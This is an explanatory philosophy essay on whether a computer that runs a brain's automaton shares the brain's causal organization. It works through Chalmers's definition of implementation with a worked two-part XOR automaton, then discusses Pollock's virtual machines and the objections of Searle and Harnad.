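# Does a different machine that simulates a brain's automaton have the brain's causal organization?

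## What it means to run a brain's automaton on another machine

An automaton is an abstract machine that passes through a series of states in discrete steps, according to fixed rules. Philosophers of mind have used automata to describe brains since the 1960s. A brain's automaton can be defined by dividing the brain into parts, such as neurons, giving each part a finite number of states, and writing a rule for each part that determines its next state from the current states of the parts that act on it. Nobody has written one down for a human brain. But because it would consist only of states and rules, a digital computer with enough memory could in principle run it as a program, even though the computer has a few processors and a bank of memory cells instead of neurons and synapses. A transformer, the type of neural network that underlies today's language models, could in principle run it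 too.

Philosophers disagree about whether a computer running a brain's automaton would have the brain's own pattern of cause and effect, carried by different materials, or only a representation of that pattern, as a weather program represents a storm without producing wind. The answer matters to the study of consciousness because, on one influential view, experience depends on that pattern and on nothing else about the brain. Comparing the positions requires an exact account of what it means to run an automaton, and much of the debate starts from David Chalmers's account.

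### Automata with a single state

A finite-state automaton (FSA) has lists of internal states, inputs, and outputs, and a table that gives the next state and the output for each combination of state and input. A coin-operated turnstile can be described as an FSA with two states. When it is locked, a coin unlocks it and a push does nothing. When it is unlocked, a push lets one person through and locks it again, and another coin does nothing.

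The steel turnstile implements the table, which is an abstraction. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012, written in 1993) defines implementation using a mapping, a rule for which physical states count as which states of the automaton. A physical system implements an FSA if some mapping meets the following condition for every line of the table. Whenever the system is in a physical state that maps to the line's old state and receives an input that maps to the line's input, this reliably causes it to enter a physical state that maps to the line's new state and to produce the matching output.

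The words "reliably" and "every line" are there because of an argument, published by Hilary Putnam in 1988, that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through it step by step. The example is a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that only alternates between states A and B. Radiation from outside keeps altering the rock minutely, so its total physical state never repeats. Putnam divides the seven minutes into seven stages, groups the odd-numbered stages together as a and the even-numbered ones as b, and maps a to A and b to B. Under this mapping, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA. The same method works for any automaton without inputs, so if minds come from implementing the right automaton, rocks have minds.

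Chalmers answers that the rock matches only the record of one run, whereas an automaton's rules also cover runs that never take place. Each rule is a counterfactual, a claim about what the system would do in a certain state, whether or not that state ever occurs. Putnam's rock doesn't satisfy these counterfactuals. If its surroundings had been slightly different at 12:03, it might have ended up in a state that belongs to neither group. And if the automaton also has states C and D that this run never visits, the mapping assigns no physical states to them, so the rock doesn't implement a rule that takes C to D.

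The stricter definition rules out less than one would hope. Chalmers proves that a system, such as the rock, implements every FSA without inputs, counterfactuals included, if it contains a clock (any subsystem that reliably steps through a sequence of states) and a dial (any subsystem that stays in whichever of its many positions it starts in). The result for FSAs with inputs is more limited. A system that also records all its inputs implements every FSA whose outward behaviour it shares. His example is a device that prints zero whatever number it receives. With a dial and an input recorder added, it counts as an implementation of a far more elaborate automaton that tests each number for primality and then prints zero regardless of the result.

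A state of an FSA is a label with no internal structure, so a sufficiently ingenious mapping can assign the labels to any system that has enough distinct physical states. This makes an FSA inadequate for describing a brain. A table of a person's brain as an FSA would contain entries such as "state 4,318 with input 12 leads to state 977" and would leave out every fact about which neuron acts on which.

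### Automata with parts

Chalmers's remedy is the combinatorial-state automaton (CSA), whose overall state is a list of component states. Each component has a finite number of possible values and its own rule for updating its value based on the input and the components' previous values. For any finite CSA, some FSA can compute the same things, but the two differ in how much they require of a physical system that implements them.

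A very small CSA is enough to show how this works. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, use one with two parts, x and y, each of which is 0 or 1, and an input u, which is also 0 or 1. At every step the next x is the present y. The next y is x XOR u, which is 1 if exactly one of x and u is 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is the present x. Two values of x, two of y and two of u make eight combinations, and so eight transition rules:

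| x now | y now | input u | next x | next y | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the automaton starts at (0,0) and receives no input, it stays there. A single pulse of u = 1 sends it to (0,1), after which it alternates between (0,1) and (1,0), and its output alternates between 0 and 1, until another pulse arrives. A second pulse returns the automaton to (0,0) if it arrives at (1,0), but sends it to (1,1), where the output stays at 1, if it arrives at (0,1).

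The quiet run is a good test of the definition because a pebble labeled "(0,0)" matches that run, since it, too, stays as it is and puts out nothing. The pebble fails on the other seven rows of the table.

Chalmers gives conditions for a physical system to implement a CSA. The system must divide into components, one for each component of the automaton, and a mapping must pair the physical states of each component with the values of its counterpart. For every transition rule, if the physical components are in states that map to the old values and the input maps to the rule's input, this must reliably cause them to enter states that map to the new values and to give the right output.

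Kanai and Ma describe a machine that passes this test. It has two physical registers, one for x and one for y, and an input register for u. At each step, it copies the old y into the x register and writes the XOR of the old x and the input into the y register. The registers could be silicon flip-flops or any other stable medium. To check the machine, one would set the registers to each of the four combinations, apply each input, and read the result. The machine has to give the correct results for the bottom row of the table even if it stays at (0,0) whenever it runs.

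Chalmers also requires the components to occupy distinct physical regions, and the small automaton shows why. Imagine a device with a single dial that has four positions, one for each combination of x and y, and a mechanism that turns the dial according to the table. It implements the corresponding FSA, but no part of it is x and no part of it is y. One could still define "x is 1" to mean that the dial is in its third or fourth position, and "y is 1" to mean that it is in its second or fourth. If this were allowed, the dial would count as an implementation of the CSA, and requiring parts would add nothing. So whatever makes the difference between x = 0 and x = 1 must lie in one region of the device, and whatever makes the difference for y must lie in another.

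This makes the conditions very hard to satisfy. Chalmers considers a CSA with 1,000 components that can each take ten values. It has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ overall states, and each one places a constraint on the physical system. He estimates the chance that an arbitrary system would satisfy them all at less than one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰)^(10¹⁰⁰⁰), so a rock or a wall almost certainly would not.

Chalmers admits that his conditions may be too weak, because an artificial device in which every component stores the entire previous state of all the components could still satisfy them. Such a device with three components would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps, so none will ever exist. Still, Chalmers thinks that even a merely logically possible device of this kind shouldn't count as an implementation. He suggests that a finished definition might require one uniform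 causal mechanism behind each transition, but he doesn't say how to spell that out.

The conditions may also be too strong, and this problem matters far more for real computers. An ordinary machine with virtual memory does not keep a given value in a fixed place. It stores the value wherever there is room and keeps a pointer to the location. A program that runs the two-part automaton this way has no single region that serves as x from one step to the next. Chalmers suggests either loosening the requirement of distinct regions or proceeding in two stages. In the two-stage version, the machine implements a larger and more complicated CSA, which includes the pointers, under the strict conditions, and the larger CSA stands in a purely mathematical relation to the small one. He leaves the choice open. The two-stage version is convenient, but a sceptic can ask whether a mathematical relation between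 two automata is enough for one to have the causal organization of the other.

### Scaling up to a brain

A brain-sized CSA would have the same ingredients as the two-part one. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) lists them as a number of components, a set of possible states for each, and rules for how each component's next state depends on the inputs and the components' previous states, and how the outputs depend on those states. If the components are neurons, there would be about 10¹¹ of them. If other cells, such as the glia that surround neurons, turn out to play a role of their own, they would be components too.

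A brain's automaton is too large to write out as a table. Even if each neuron had only two states, the number of overall states would have about thirty billion digits. Instead, one would write a rule for each neuron in terms of the neurons that feed into it, just as the two short formulas for x and y replace eight rows of a table.

All this assumes that a finite number of states per part is enough, although voltages and chemical concentrations vary continuously. Chalmers defends this assumption by arguing that brains are noisy. Noise would disrupt any function that depended on the tenth decimal place of some quantity, so a sufficiently fine-grained discrete automaton will behave as the brain might have behaved had the noise been slightly different. This is plausible as a claim about biology, but he grants that it would be false if some cognitive capacity turned out to need infinite precision.

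### Causal topology, hosts and guests

On this account, a CSA captures a system's causal topology, or causal organization, which is the pattern of interaction among its parts, regardless of what the parts are made of or how the connections between them work. In the two-part automaton, y drives x, x and the input together drive y, and x drives the output. An intervention, which sets one part to a chosen value from outside, reveals this pattern. Setting x to 1 while the automaton rests at (0,0) changes the output at once and flips the next y, but doesn't affect the next x, which depends only on y. A version built from water tanks and valves would respond in the same way and have the same causal topology.

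Moving or stretching a system, or replacing a part with another that does the same local job, doesn't change its causal topology. Chalmers gives the example of replacing a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one. A system has a causal topology at several levels, or grains, which differ in the size of the parts and the length of the time step. A brain can be described as two hemispheres that influence each other, or as billions of neurons. Chalmers takes the relevant level to be one fine enough to determine the system's behaviour and its dispositions to behave, which for a brain is probably the level of neurons or something coarser.

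Levels multiply once one machine runs another. Call the physical machine that runs a simulation the host, and the automaton that it runs the guest. The guest may be a brain automaton or the two-part example. A virtual machine is a machine that has states and rules of its own but exists only because some other machine runs it. Simulation here is a neutral word for running a model of a system, and it leaves open whether the system's organization comes along. If the host really does have the causal organization of the brain whose automaton it runs, that is duplication of organization, whatever the host's material. (Kanai and Ma use "duplication" more narrowly, for copies that share the original's physical constitution too.)

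The host may need several operations to carry out one guest step, which is one update of the whole guest. For example, a processor that executes one instruction at a time cannot copy y into x and then compute the new y from the old x, because the copy overwrites the old x. It has to save the old x in a spare cell first. A single processor running a brain automaton would need many billions of operations per guest step. Whether values that one processor rewrites in turn really interact with each other is disputed.

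The parties to this debate agree that one physical system can implement several automata at once. Chalmers notes that a computer can run two programs side by side, and that a program can implement a second program that implements a third. If two of the automata in one computer were each sufficient for a mind, he would expect two minds. He therefore proposes that a mind belongs to a pair, the physical system together with an automaton it implements. A computer simulating a brain has at least two candidates for the automaton in that pair, the one that describes the hardware and the brain's.

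### Why the brain's automaton has to carry the weight

The question matters because of a principle Chalmers defends, called organizational invariance. It holds that if a system has conscious experiences, any other system with the same functional organization at a fine enough grain, and in a corresponding state, has experiences of exactly the same kind. By functional organization he means the abstract pattern of causal interaction among components. The states must correspond because a sleeping twin with an identical brain does not share the waking twin's experiences. The principle is a claim about the laws of nature in the actual world, so the mere conceivability of an unconscious copy does not refute it.

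The principle also gives only a sufficient condition for consciousness, which is having the organization of a conscious brain. It implies nothing about a system with some other organization, which might have different experiences or none. Chalmers makes this point in response to John Searle's scenario in which silicon replacements for neurons leave a patient paralysed. He writes that if the silicon fails to duplicate the organization, the principle "does not even come into play".

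The principle covers only functional isomorphs, meaning systems whose parts have the same causal dependencies at a grain that fixes all their behavioural capacities, and which are in corresponding states at corresponding times. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that the principle could therefore be true even if the laws of nature allowed no isomorph of a human brain except one made of neurons, glia and the like. Mogensen also disputes Chalmers's case for the principle, which rests on thought experiments about replacing neurons one at a time.

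A digital computer's hardware consists of processors, buses, a clock and memory cells, and nobody supposes that these interact causally the way neurons in a cortex do. Judged by its hardware, the computer is not an isomorph of anyone's brain, so the principle does not apply to it. The principle can apply only through the automaton the computer runs. If running the brain's automaton gives the computer the brain's causal topology, the principle implies that the computer has the brain's experiences. Otherwise, the principle gives no reason either to expect experience in the computer or to rule it out.

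Whether the host has the brain's causal organization is a separate question from whether experience comes with that organization, though people often answer the two together. Someone who thinks that experience needs living cells can grant that the computer has the organization and still deny that it feels anything. Someone else can fully accept that experience comes with the organization but deny that a computer running a program has that organization. The two-part automaton helps keep the questions apart because presumably nobody thinks it is conscious, so one can ask whether a host has its organization without considering minds.

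There are four main positions. Chalmers holds that any host that implements the brain's automaton has the brain's causal topology, however indirectly it moves from one state to the next. Searle and others object that the host only represents the brain's organization, so a simulated brain is no more a mind than a simulated hurricane is a hurricane. Proponents of integrated information theory (IIT), which identifies consciousness with the irreducible cause-effect structure of a physical system, consider the causal structure of the hardware itself, not the program it runs. Kanai and Ma think the answer depends on how the simulation is built. In their view, a host has the brain's organization only if its own physical states, and how they respond to interventions, match the brain's. They leave open whether an ordinary digital computer would meet this condition.

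## The view that the host takes on the brain's organization

Chalmers argues that a computer that runs a brain's automaton in the right way has the brain's causal organization. His argument depends on two claims. The first is that the CSA is a "perfect formalization" of causal topology, which leaves nothing about the topology out. The second is that a running computer can meet the conditions for implementing a CSA. A program in a file does nothing by itself, but when a computer runs it, Chalmers says, circuits and voltages "push each other around" much as neurons do.

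### The two-part automaton on one processor

The small automaton from Kanai and Ma shows what meeting the conditions involves. Their machine updates x and y at the same time. An ordinary processor executes one instruction at a time, so consider instead a machine with five memory cells, called X, Y, U, SPARE and OUT, and a processor that keeps repeating four instructions:

1. Copy X into SPARE.
2. Copy SPARE into OUT.
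3. Copy Y into X.
4. Write SPARE XOR U into Y.

One lap through the four instructions is one guest step. The mapping applies whenever the processor is about to begin a lap. At that moment a 1 in X counts as x = 1, a 1 in Y counts as y = 1, and the content of U is the input. The content of SPARE doesn't matter, because the first instruction overwrites it. Here is what the cells hold in each of the eight cases, next to what the guest's rules require:

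| X, Y at start | U | SPARE | OUT | new X | new Y | guest's next (x, y) and output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0,0), 0 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0,1), 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | (1,0), 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | (1,1), 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (0,1), 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (0,0), 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1,1), 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1,0), 1 |

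All eight rows agree. In the paper on rocks, Chalmers adds that a transition must hold however the system got into its starting state. The machine also meets this requirement, because a 1 in X has the same effects whether the previous lap or a technician with a probe put it there.

The mapping has to mention the start of a lap. If the guest is at (0,1) and receives no input, its next state is (1,0), but after the third instruction X and Y both hold 1. Anyone who read the cells at that moment would conclude that the guest was at (1,1), a state it never enters on this run. Physical states in the middle of a lap therefore map to no guest state. Philosophers disagree about whether these half-finished updates count against the host, but Chalmers's conditions permit them. The host must get reliably from one mapped state to the next, and it may pass through any states in between. Chalmers takes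 a similar view of Turing machines, the abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape. Writing a symbol and moving the head can count as one transition or two, and he thinks the choice matters little.

An intervention on the host has the same consequences as the corresponding intervention on the guest. If the machine is idling with every cell at 0 and we set X to 1 by hand at the start of a lap, then on that lap OUT and Y become 1 and X goes back to 0. On the next lap X becomes 1 and Y becomes 0, and the two cells keep alternating until a pulse arrives. The guest does the same if we set x to 1. If we set Y to 1 instead, OUT stays at 0 on that lap, and afterwards X is 1 and Y is 0. This also matches the guest, where y acts only on x.

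A machine that plays back a recording fetches the next pair of values from a stored list on each lap (0 and 1, then 1 and 0, then 0 and 1 again) and writes them into X and Y. If nobody touches it, its cells alternate exactly as the host's do. But setting X to 1 by hand has no effect on the next Y, which comes from the list, so the machine's causal organization differs from the host's. Anybody with a probe could establish the difference without any view about what the cells represent, which makes this a good example for Chalmers's side.

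### Virtual machines as physical processes

Most software is further from the hardware than this, but Pollock (2005), in *Virtual Machines and the Mind/Body Problem*, argues that the parts of a running program are as physical as anything else. His example is a word processor. Starting it creates a machine with windows, files and text, and this machine affects the monitor and the printer. It isn't the computer itself, since two copies can run on one computer at once, and since the word processor ceases to exist when the user quits while the computer remains. Pollock compares the two to a statue and the lump of clay it is made from. A sculptor can squash the statue and still have the clay, or hollow the statue out and still have the statue, though no longer the same lump. The statue and the lump are therefore different things, but both are physical.

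When the word processor changes state, the computer changes physical state. Pollock holds that these are the same event, just as a flash of lightning is an electrical discharge. A change in the virtual machine can therefore have effects without a separate "virtual" world of causes alongside the physical one.

He also gives an account of which physical states realize a virtual state, and it allows for data that move around in memory. Each virtual state corresponds to a class of physical states, any of which would realize it. If the word processor's rules lead from state S1 to state S2, then being in any member of S1's class must cause the computer to enter some member of S2's class. No physical state may belong to two classes, so the members have to include quite a lot. A physical state realizes an open window only if it also includes the fact that the word processor is running and the facts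 about where in memory it is. Similarly, in the register machine, a 1 in X counts as x = 1 only if the four instructions are still in memory and the processor is at the top of the lap.

Pollock's classes can look like arbitrary collections, and some critics of Putnam's rock argument object that its mapping relies on such unnatural groupings. Chalmers doesn't use that objection because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it. Anyone who used it against the rock would also have trouble with every program that moves its data around.

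Pollock's basic definition, however, treats a virtual state as a single unit without parts. This makes the virtual machine an FSA, which is much too easy to implement, since a clock and a dial are enough. A second version in his appendix solves most of this problem. In it, a virtual state contains objects, such as windows and files, and the mapping assigns each object a part of the physical machine. A brain automaton would need this version, with one object for each simulated neuron. The version resembles Chalmers's requirement of distinct regions, except that the part that realizes an object may change from one moment to the next.

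### Stacking one machine on another

A computer that ran a brain's automaton would probably have several layers between its circuits and the simulated neurons. In Pollock's example, a word processor runs on a virtual machine described by assembly language, which runs on another described by machine code, which runs on the physical computer. According to the layering argument, if the host implements a virtual machine and the virtual machine implements the guest, then the host implements the guest, however many layers lie between them.

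The proof applies two mappings in turn, f from the host's physical states to the virtual machine's states and g from the virtual machine's states to the guest's. Suppose the host is in a physical state h that maps to the guest state s, so that g(f(h)) = s, and the guest's rules lead from s to s′. Because the virtual machine implements the guest, its state f(h) leads, after one or more of its own steps, to a state v′ with g(v′) = s′. Because the host implements the virtual machine, h leads to a physical state h′ with f(h′) = v′. Hence g(f(h′)) = s′, as the guest's rule requires. This holds for every physical state that maps to a guest state, so every rule of the guest holds in the host.

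This bears on the worry that the relation between a virtual machine and its guest is merely mathematical. The proof uses mathematics only to help construct a mapping from the physical states of an object to the states of the guest. The object either satisfies the conditions under that mapping or it doesn't.

The composition works only under certain conditions, though. The host must implement every part of the virtual machine's table that some guest transition would use, including parts that this run never uses. Otherwise the host would not implement the guest's unvisited transitions. The virtual machine must always finish a guest step, however many of its own steps that takes, and its state must mark when it has finished. The input must stay in place until the virtual machine reads it, because if U changed in the middle of a lap, the register machine would follow the wrong row of the table.

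Host errors also accumulate over each guest step. If a guest step takes a trillion host operations and any single failure spoils it, each operation must fail less than about once in 10¹⁴ times for 99 percent of guest steps to come out right. Chalmers asks only that transitions be reliable, and Pollock explicitly allows exceptions, such as a stray cosmic ray, provided the machine's physical structure normally makes the description true. Whether reliability is read strictly or leniently, these errors are not a serious obstacle in principle.

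The condition about parts is harder to meet. A virtual machine could have two cells, P and Q, where Q holds y and P holds x XOR y, so that x is P XOR Q. The machine updates itself correctly if the next P is P XOR U and the next Q is P XOR Q XOR U. The combined states of the two cells then obey all eight of the guest's rules. But x has no region of its own. Flipping P changes only x, while flipping Q changes both x and y, so x depends partly on the cell that determines y. Under this mapping, the machine implements the four-state FSA that corresponds to the guest, but not the CSA.

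The guest's parts carry through the layers only if each has its own group of virtual-machine components, with no component in two groups, and each of those components has its own region of the host. A simulator that reserves separate memory cells for every neuron throughout the run meets this condition, but one that compresses many neurons into a shared code may not, even if it computes exactly the same thing. Virtual memory is a borderline case, because a single table of pointers helps determine where both x and y are. One can treat the pointers as background, like the stored program, and let x's region move whenever they change, which loosens the requirement of distinct regions, as Chalmers contemplates.

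When these conditions hold, the layering argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject the definition of implementation or the claim that a CSA captures all of a causal organization. For example, one could hold that the organization includes the route by which one part influences another, or that the parts must act at the same time. The definition includes neither, which Chalmers considers a virtue because he introduced causal topology to leave out how the connections work.

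### Properties that come with the organization

If the host has the brain's causal topology, it also has the brain's organizational invariants, which Chalmers defines as properties that survive every change that preserves causal topology. Most properties aren't invariants. An aeroplane keeps its causal topology when it lands, but it stops flying because flying depends on height. Digestion depends on chemistry, so if someone gradually replaced the parts of a digestive system with pieces of metal that interacted in the same pattern, the result would not break down food or extract energy from it. Being a tube of toothpaste depends on both shape and contents, so a tube stops being one if we swap the toothpaste for peanut butter.

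The two-part automaton has both invariant and non-invariant properties. Its weight is not an invariant, because a version with water tanks weighs more than one with registers. Going back to rest when a second pulse arrives at (1,0) is an invariant, and the register machine actually does this rather than only simulating it.

Chalmers uses the distinction to decide when a computer model replicates a property and when it merely simulates it. A model replicates the invariants and simulates everything else. A model of a hurricane isn't a hurricane, because a hurricane by definition involves wind and air. He concludes that a model of a mind would be a mind if mental properties are invariants. For properties like belief, learning and perception, he relies on the philosophers David Armstrong and David Lewis, who define them by their causal roles. He makes an exception for properties that partly depend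 on the outside world, such as knowledge. A system that knows it is raining would lose this knowledge if we moved it somewhere dry, even if nothing inside it changed. He needs a separate argument for conscious experience, because he doesn't think anyone can define it by a causal role.

The distinction can't show that the host has the brain's organization. Chalmers writes that a simulation will share the modelled system's causal topology "if appropriately designed", and his remarks about hurricanes and digestion concern only what follows if it does. Only the conditions on implementation, and the layering argument where there are layers, can show that the host has that topology.

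### From neurons to a single demon

Chalmers also argues for the same conclusion by imagining a brain that is changed little by little. The argument is part of his reply to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese notes by following written rules. The person doesn't understand the notes, and Searle infers that running a program doesn't produce understanding. Chalmers supposes that the rules simulate a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron, with a slip of paper for each neuron. He then asks us to imagine turning the brain into the room.

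At the start, a little demon replaces each neuron, receiving the same signals and passing on the same effects. This assumes that a neuron contributes only its local rule to the causal organization, and that the demons always follow that rule. The first assumption is close to true by definition, since Chalmers holds that replacing a small part with another that does the same local job preserves topology.

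Next, one demon takes over the work of two neighbouring demons. A signal used to pass between the neighbours, but now a single demon reads one record and alters the other. We have to assume that a link through this demon is still a link between the same two parts, and that the demon keeps the two records apart, so that each value still has its own region.

Repeating the merger leads to one demon and about 10¹¹ slips of paper. The argument depends on each merger preserving the topology completely. If each one lost a little of it, a long enough series could lose it all, even if no single merger seemed important. The argument also requires that speed not matter, because at one second per slip, a single guest step would take more than 3,000 years. The conditions for implementing a CSA don't specify how long a step lasts, so they allow this, but it's fair to ask whether a brain's organization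 includes its pace. The demon also needs a second set of slips for the new values, for the same reason that the register machine needs SPARE.

Chalmers's last variation is the most doubtful by his own standards. He suggests that the demon could memorize the slips and do the calculations in its head. The demon would implement the CSA only if its memory of each neuron occupied a separate region of its brain. If its memories overlap, as P and Q did, the demon computes the right answers but lacks the separate parts that the CSA requires.

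Chalmers calls the demon a "causal facilitator" and expects any experiences to belong to the whole system rather than to the demon. But Pollock's discussion of a related case shows a problem with a facilitator that has a will of its own. Ned Block imagined the government of China organizing its citizens to mimic the functional organization of a human being for a short time, and argued that the nation would have no mental states as a result. Pollock agrees, but on the ground that the citizens are free agents. No physical structure ensures that they'll follow the rules, so they don't implement the automaton. If someone built a structure of people in which physical law did ensure it, Pollock thinks Block's verdict would no longer be obvious. By the same reasoning, a demon who could choose to stop following the rules doesn't implement the automaton either. Physical law does ensure that a processor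 follows its rules, so in this respect Chalmers's conclusion is easier to defend for a computer than for the room.

### A switch between two circuits

Chalmers uses the dancing qualia argument to connect organization with experience ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks). Suppose that two systems had the same causal topology but different experiences, because one consists of neurons and the other of silicon. We could turn one into the other by replacing neurons one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. Somewhere in the series, two systems would differ in less than a tenth of their parts and still differ in experience. If we installed the equivalent silicon circuit next to the neural circuit in which they differ, and added a switch between the two, flipping the switch would change the person's experience, say from red to blue. Flipping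 it repeatedly would make the colors "dance". But the causal topology would stay constant, so the person's thoughts, speech and dispositions would not change, and the person could never notice. Chalmers finds this absurd and concludes that systems with the same topology have the same experiences.

Searle describes a patient with silicon replacements in his brain who wants to cry out that he is going blind but hears his own voice saying that he sees a red object. Chalmers answers that every functional state in the patient is the same as before, so the wish would have to be independent of anything happening in his head.

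Now suppose the back-up is a shared processor, which stores a value for each neuron in the circuit and updates the values one after another. Electrodes connect it to the neurons around the circuit. Chalmers says the same reasons apply when one demon does the work of many neurons, though he doesn't work through the switch for that case. If the processor is fast enough to deliver its outputs on time, every neuron outside the circuit fires as it would have done, so the person still says the same things and has the same dispositions.

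In the original argument, the topology inside the circuit also stays constant, because each chip replaces one neuron. The parties disagree about whether it stays constant inside a shared processor. Someone who thinks the processor lacks the circuit's organization can accept the argument as Chalmers states it but deny that it applies to the processor, because the argument only rules out a difference in experience between systems with the same topology.

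Anyone who takes this way out must accept that a person's experience could switch between red and blue, or partly fade, while she went on sincerely reporting red and every neuron outside the circuit behaved normally. Those who find that incredible have a reason to think that the processor preserves experience whether or not it has the circuit's organization. But their reasoning would also apply to a lookup table, a list that pairs every possible history of inputs with an output, provided that it had the same effects on the surrounding neurons. Since a lookup table has nothing like the circuit's organization, the argument would support a much stronger principle than Chalmers's, that only a circuit's effects on its surroundings matter to experience. Chalmers would have reason to be wary of extending that principle to whole systems, since he concedes that a giant lookup table might reproduce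 all of a person's behaviour without having a mind.

The dancing qualia argument also weakens as the processor takes over more of the brain. While the processor runs one tenth, the other nine tenths are living neurons, and it's natural to treat them as belonging to someone who could notice a change. Once it runs nine tenths, most of what could notice the next switch is part of the simulation. Whether anyone is there to notice then depends on whether the simulated part has the brain's organization, and the argument can't establish that without assuming it. The argument does connect organization to experience when a chip replaces the brain part for part, but with a shared processor it gives strong support at the start of the replacement and rather little at the end.

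### Continuous quantities and noise

The layering argument and the argument from the demons both assume that a brain has a finite automaton for something else to run, even though many quantities in the brain vary continuously. Chalmers has several replies, but not all of them help the case for a digital host.

He points out that the CSA can be extended so that its components take real numbers as values, with restrictions on the rules that transform them. A physical system would implement it by having continuous quantities that changed in the corresponding way. Time could also be continuous, with differential equations instead of step-by-step rules. This protects the idea that organization is what matters. But a digital computer couldn't implement such an automaton, so anyone who thinks the brain's organization is essentially continuous would have to conclude that an analog machine might share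 it and a digital one could not.

The reply that appeals to noise does help. On this reply, a discrete automaton needs to do only what the brain might have done if its noise had been slightly different. This also covers chaos, in which tiny differences grow until they matter. Chalmers accepts that a simulation may diverge from the brain on a given occasion, but thinks this does no harm. He adds that noise prevents any physical system from reliably carrying out an exact continuous computation. If that's right, the brain doesn't have an exact continuous organization either, so the digital host isn't missing anything the brain has.

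Noise complicates the automaton. If we group a range of voltages just below a neuron's firing threshold into one state, some of them will lead to a spike at the next step and others won't, so no rule with a single outcome can be reliable for that state. The natural remedy is a rule that gives probabilities. Chalmers says that simple changes to his definition would cover probabilistic automata, and Pollock also allows for stochastic virtual machines but doesn't pursue the details. The source of the host's randomness might matter. A host could use thermal noise in a circuit, which would be much like the brain's noise. More commonly, it would use a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output looks random but follows entirely from a starting number. Every simulated neuron would then depend on the state of the generator, which has no counterpart in the brain.

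Chalmers thinks the whole approach would be undermined if cognition required infinite precision, or if it depended on fundamental physical laws that no computer can calculate, as the physicist Roger Penrose has speculated about quantum gravity. In the second case, no finite automaton would capture the brain's organization, so a digital host would have nothing to run. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely and says nothing in current physics supports Penrose's suggestion.

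## The view that a simulation only represents the brain's organization

Chalmers's critics hold that a computer running a brain's automaton only represents the brain's organization, as a map represents a city. In their view, the brain's neurons have this pattern of cause and effect, while the machine has a quite different one. Three arguments for this view often appear together: that a simulated storm makes nobody wet, that symbols need an interpreter, and that a brain has causal powers that a program lacks. They need separate treatment, because an argument that the organization is not enough for a mind does not show that the computer lacks the organization.

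### Storms, furnaces and planets

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) points out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn down the neighbourhood, or a simulated rainstorm to drench anyone. He thinks we have no more reason to expect a simulated mind to be a mind.

By itself, this remark is consistent with the host having the organization. A weather program divides the air into cells and works out each cell's pressure and wind from those of its neighbours. The stored values could depend on one another just as the parcels of air do, although the machine contains no water. Chalmers would say that wetness isn't an organizational invariant, so he would expect the machine to lack it.

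A common reply is that some simulated things are real instances of what they simulate. A program that simulates a pocket calculator gives correct sums, and it seems wrong to say that it only simulates adding. The storm analogy supports Searle only if minds are more like storms than like sums, so it assumes its conclusion. But the calculator example doesn't show that a simulated mind is a real mind. Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) treats "multiply 6 times 8" as a description that depends on an observer. Searle could therefore say that the simulated calculator is a real one because people can use both in the same way, whereas few people think that having a mind depends on how others use you.

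*The Causal Topography of Cognition* (Harnad 2012), a commentary on Chalmers's paper, takes the analogy further with the example of a simulated furnace, which heats only a simulated house. Harnad accepts that the computer running the simulation has a causal structure but calls it the "wrong" one. When a computer simulates the solar system, its structure is that of hardware executing an algorithm, and nothing in it orbits or attracts anything. It mirrors the planets only formally, meaning that we can systematically interpret its symbols as standing for them. In the same way, the equation x² + y² = r² captures the structure of a circle without being round. A synthetic heart has the causal properties needed to pump blood, which a computational heart lacks.

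This seems to deny that the organization is present, but a running simulation, unlike an equation on paper, responds to interventions. If we change the value in the cell that holds Jupiter's position halfway through a run, the numbers for Saturn's path will change by about as much as gravity would require, whether or not anyone interprets them. So the cells have a pattern of causal dependence, as well as a correspondence to the solar system that a reader could draw up. (Whether it matters that a processor carries every influence from one cell to another is a separate question.) The simulation lacks mass, motion and attraction. Harnad is right that a solar system needs them, and Chalmers agrees, but they disagree about whether a mind needs anything comparable.

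Harnad also explains why people might not notice if a simulated mind lacked something. He says that a brain produces behaviour, has internal activity such as nerve impulses, and cognizes, which for him involves feeling. Anybody can see that simulated planets don't move, but only the cognizer can observe the feeling, so a simulated thinker and a real one may look alike from outside. Harnad suspects that feeling is a dynamical property, like heating, which a system has only if the right differential equations govern it. He calls this view dynamism. It allows for feeling in synthetic devices and is broader than what he calls neuralism, the view that the brain's own chemistry or something close to it is essential.

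If people make this mistake, Harnad's explanation is a good one, but it doesn't show that they make it. Feeling can't be observed in others, so we couldn't see whether a computer had it or not.

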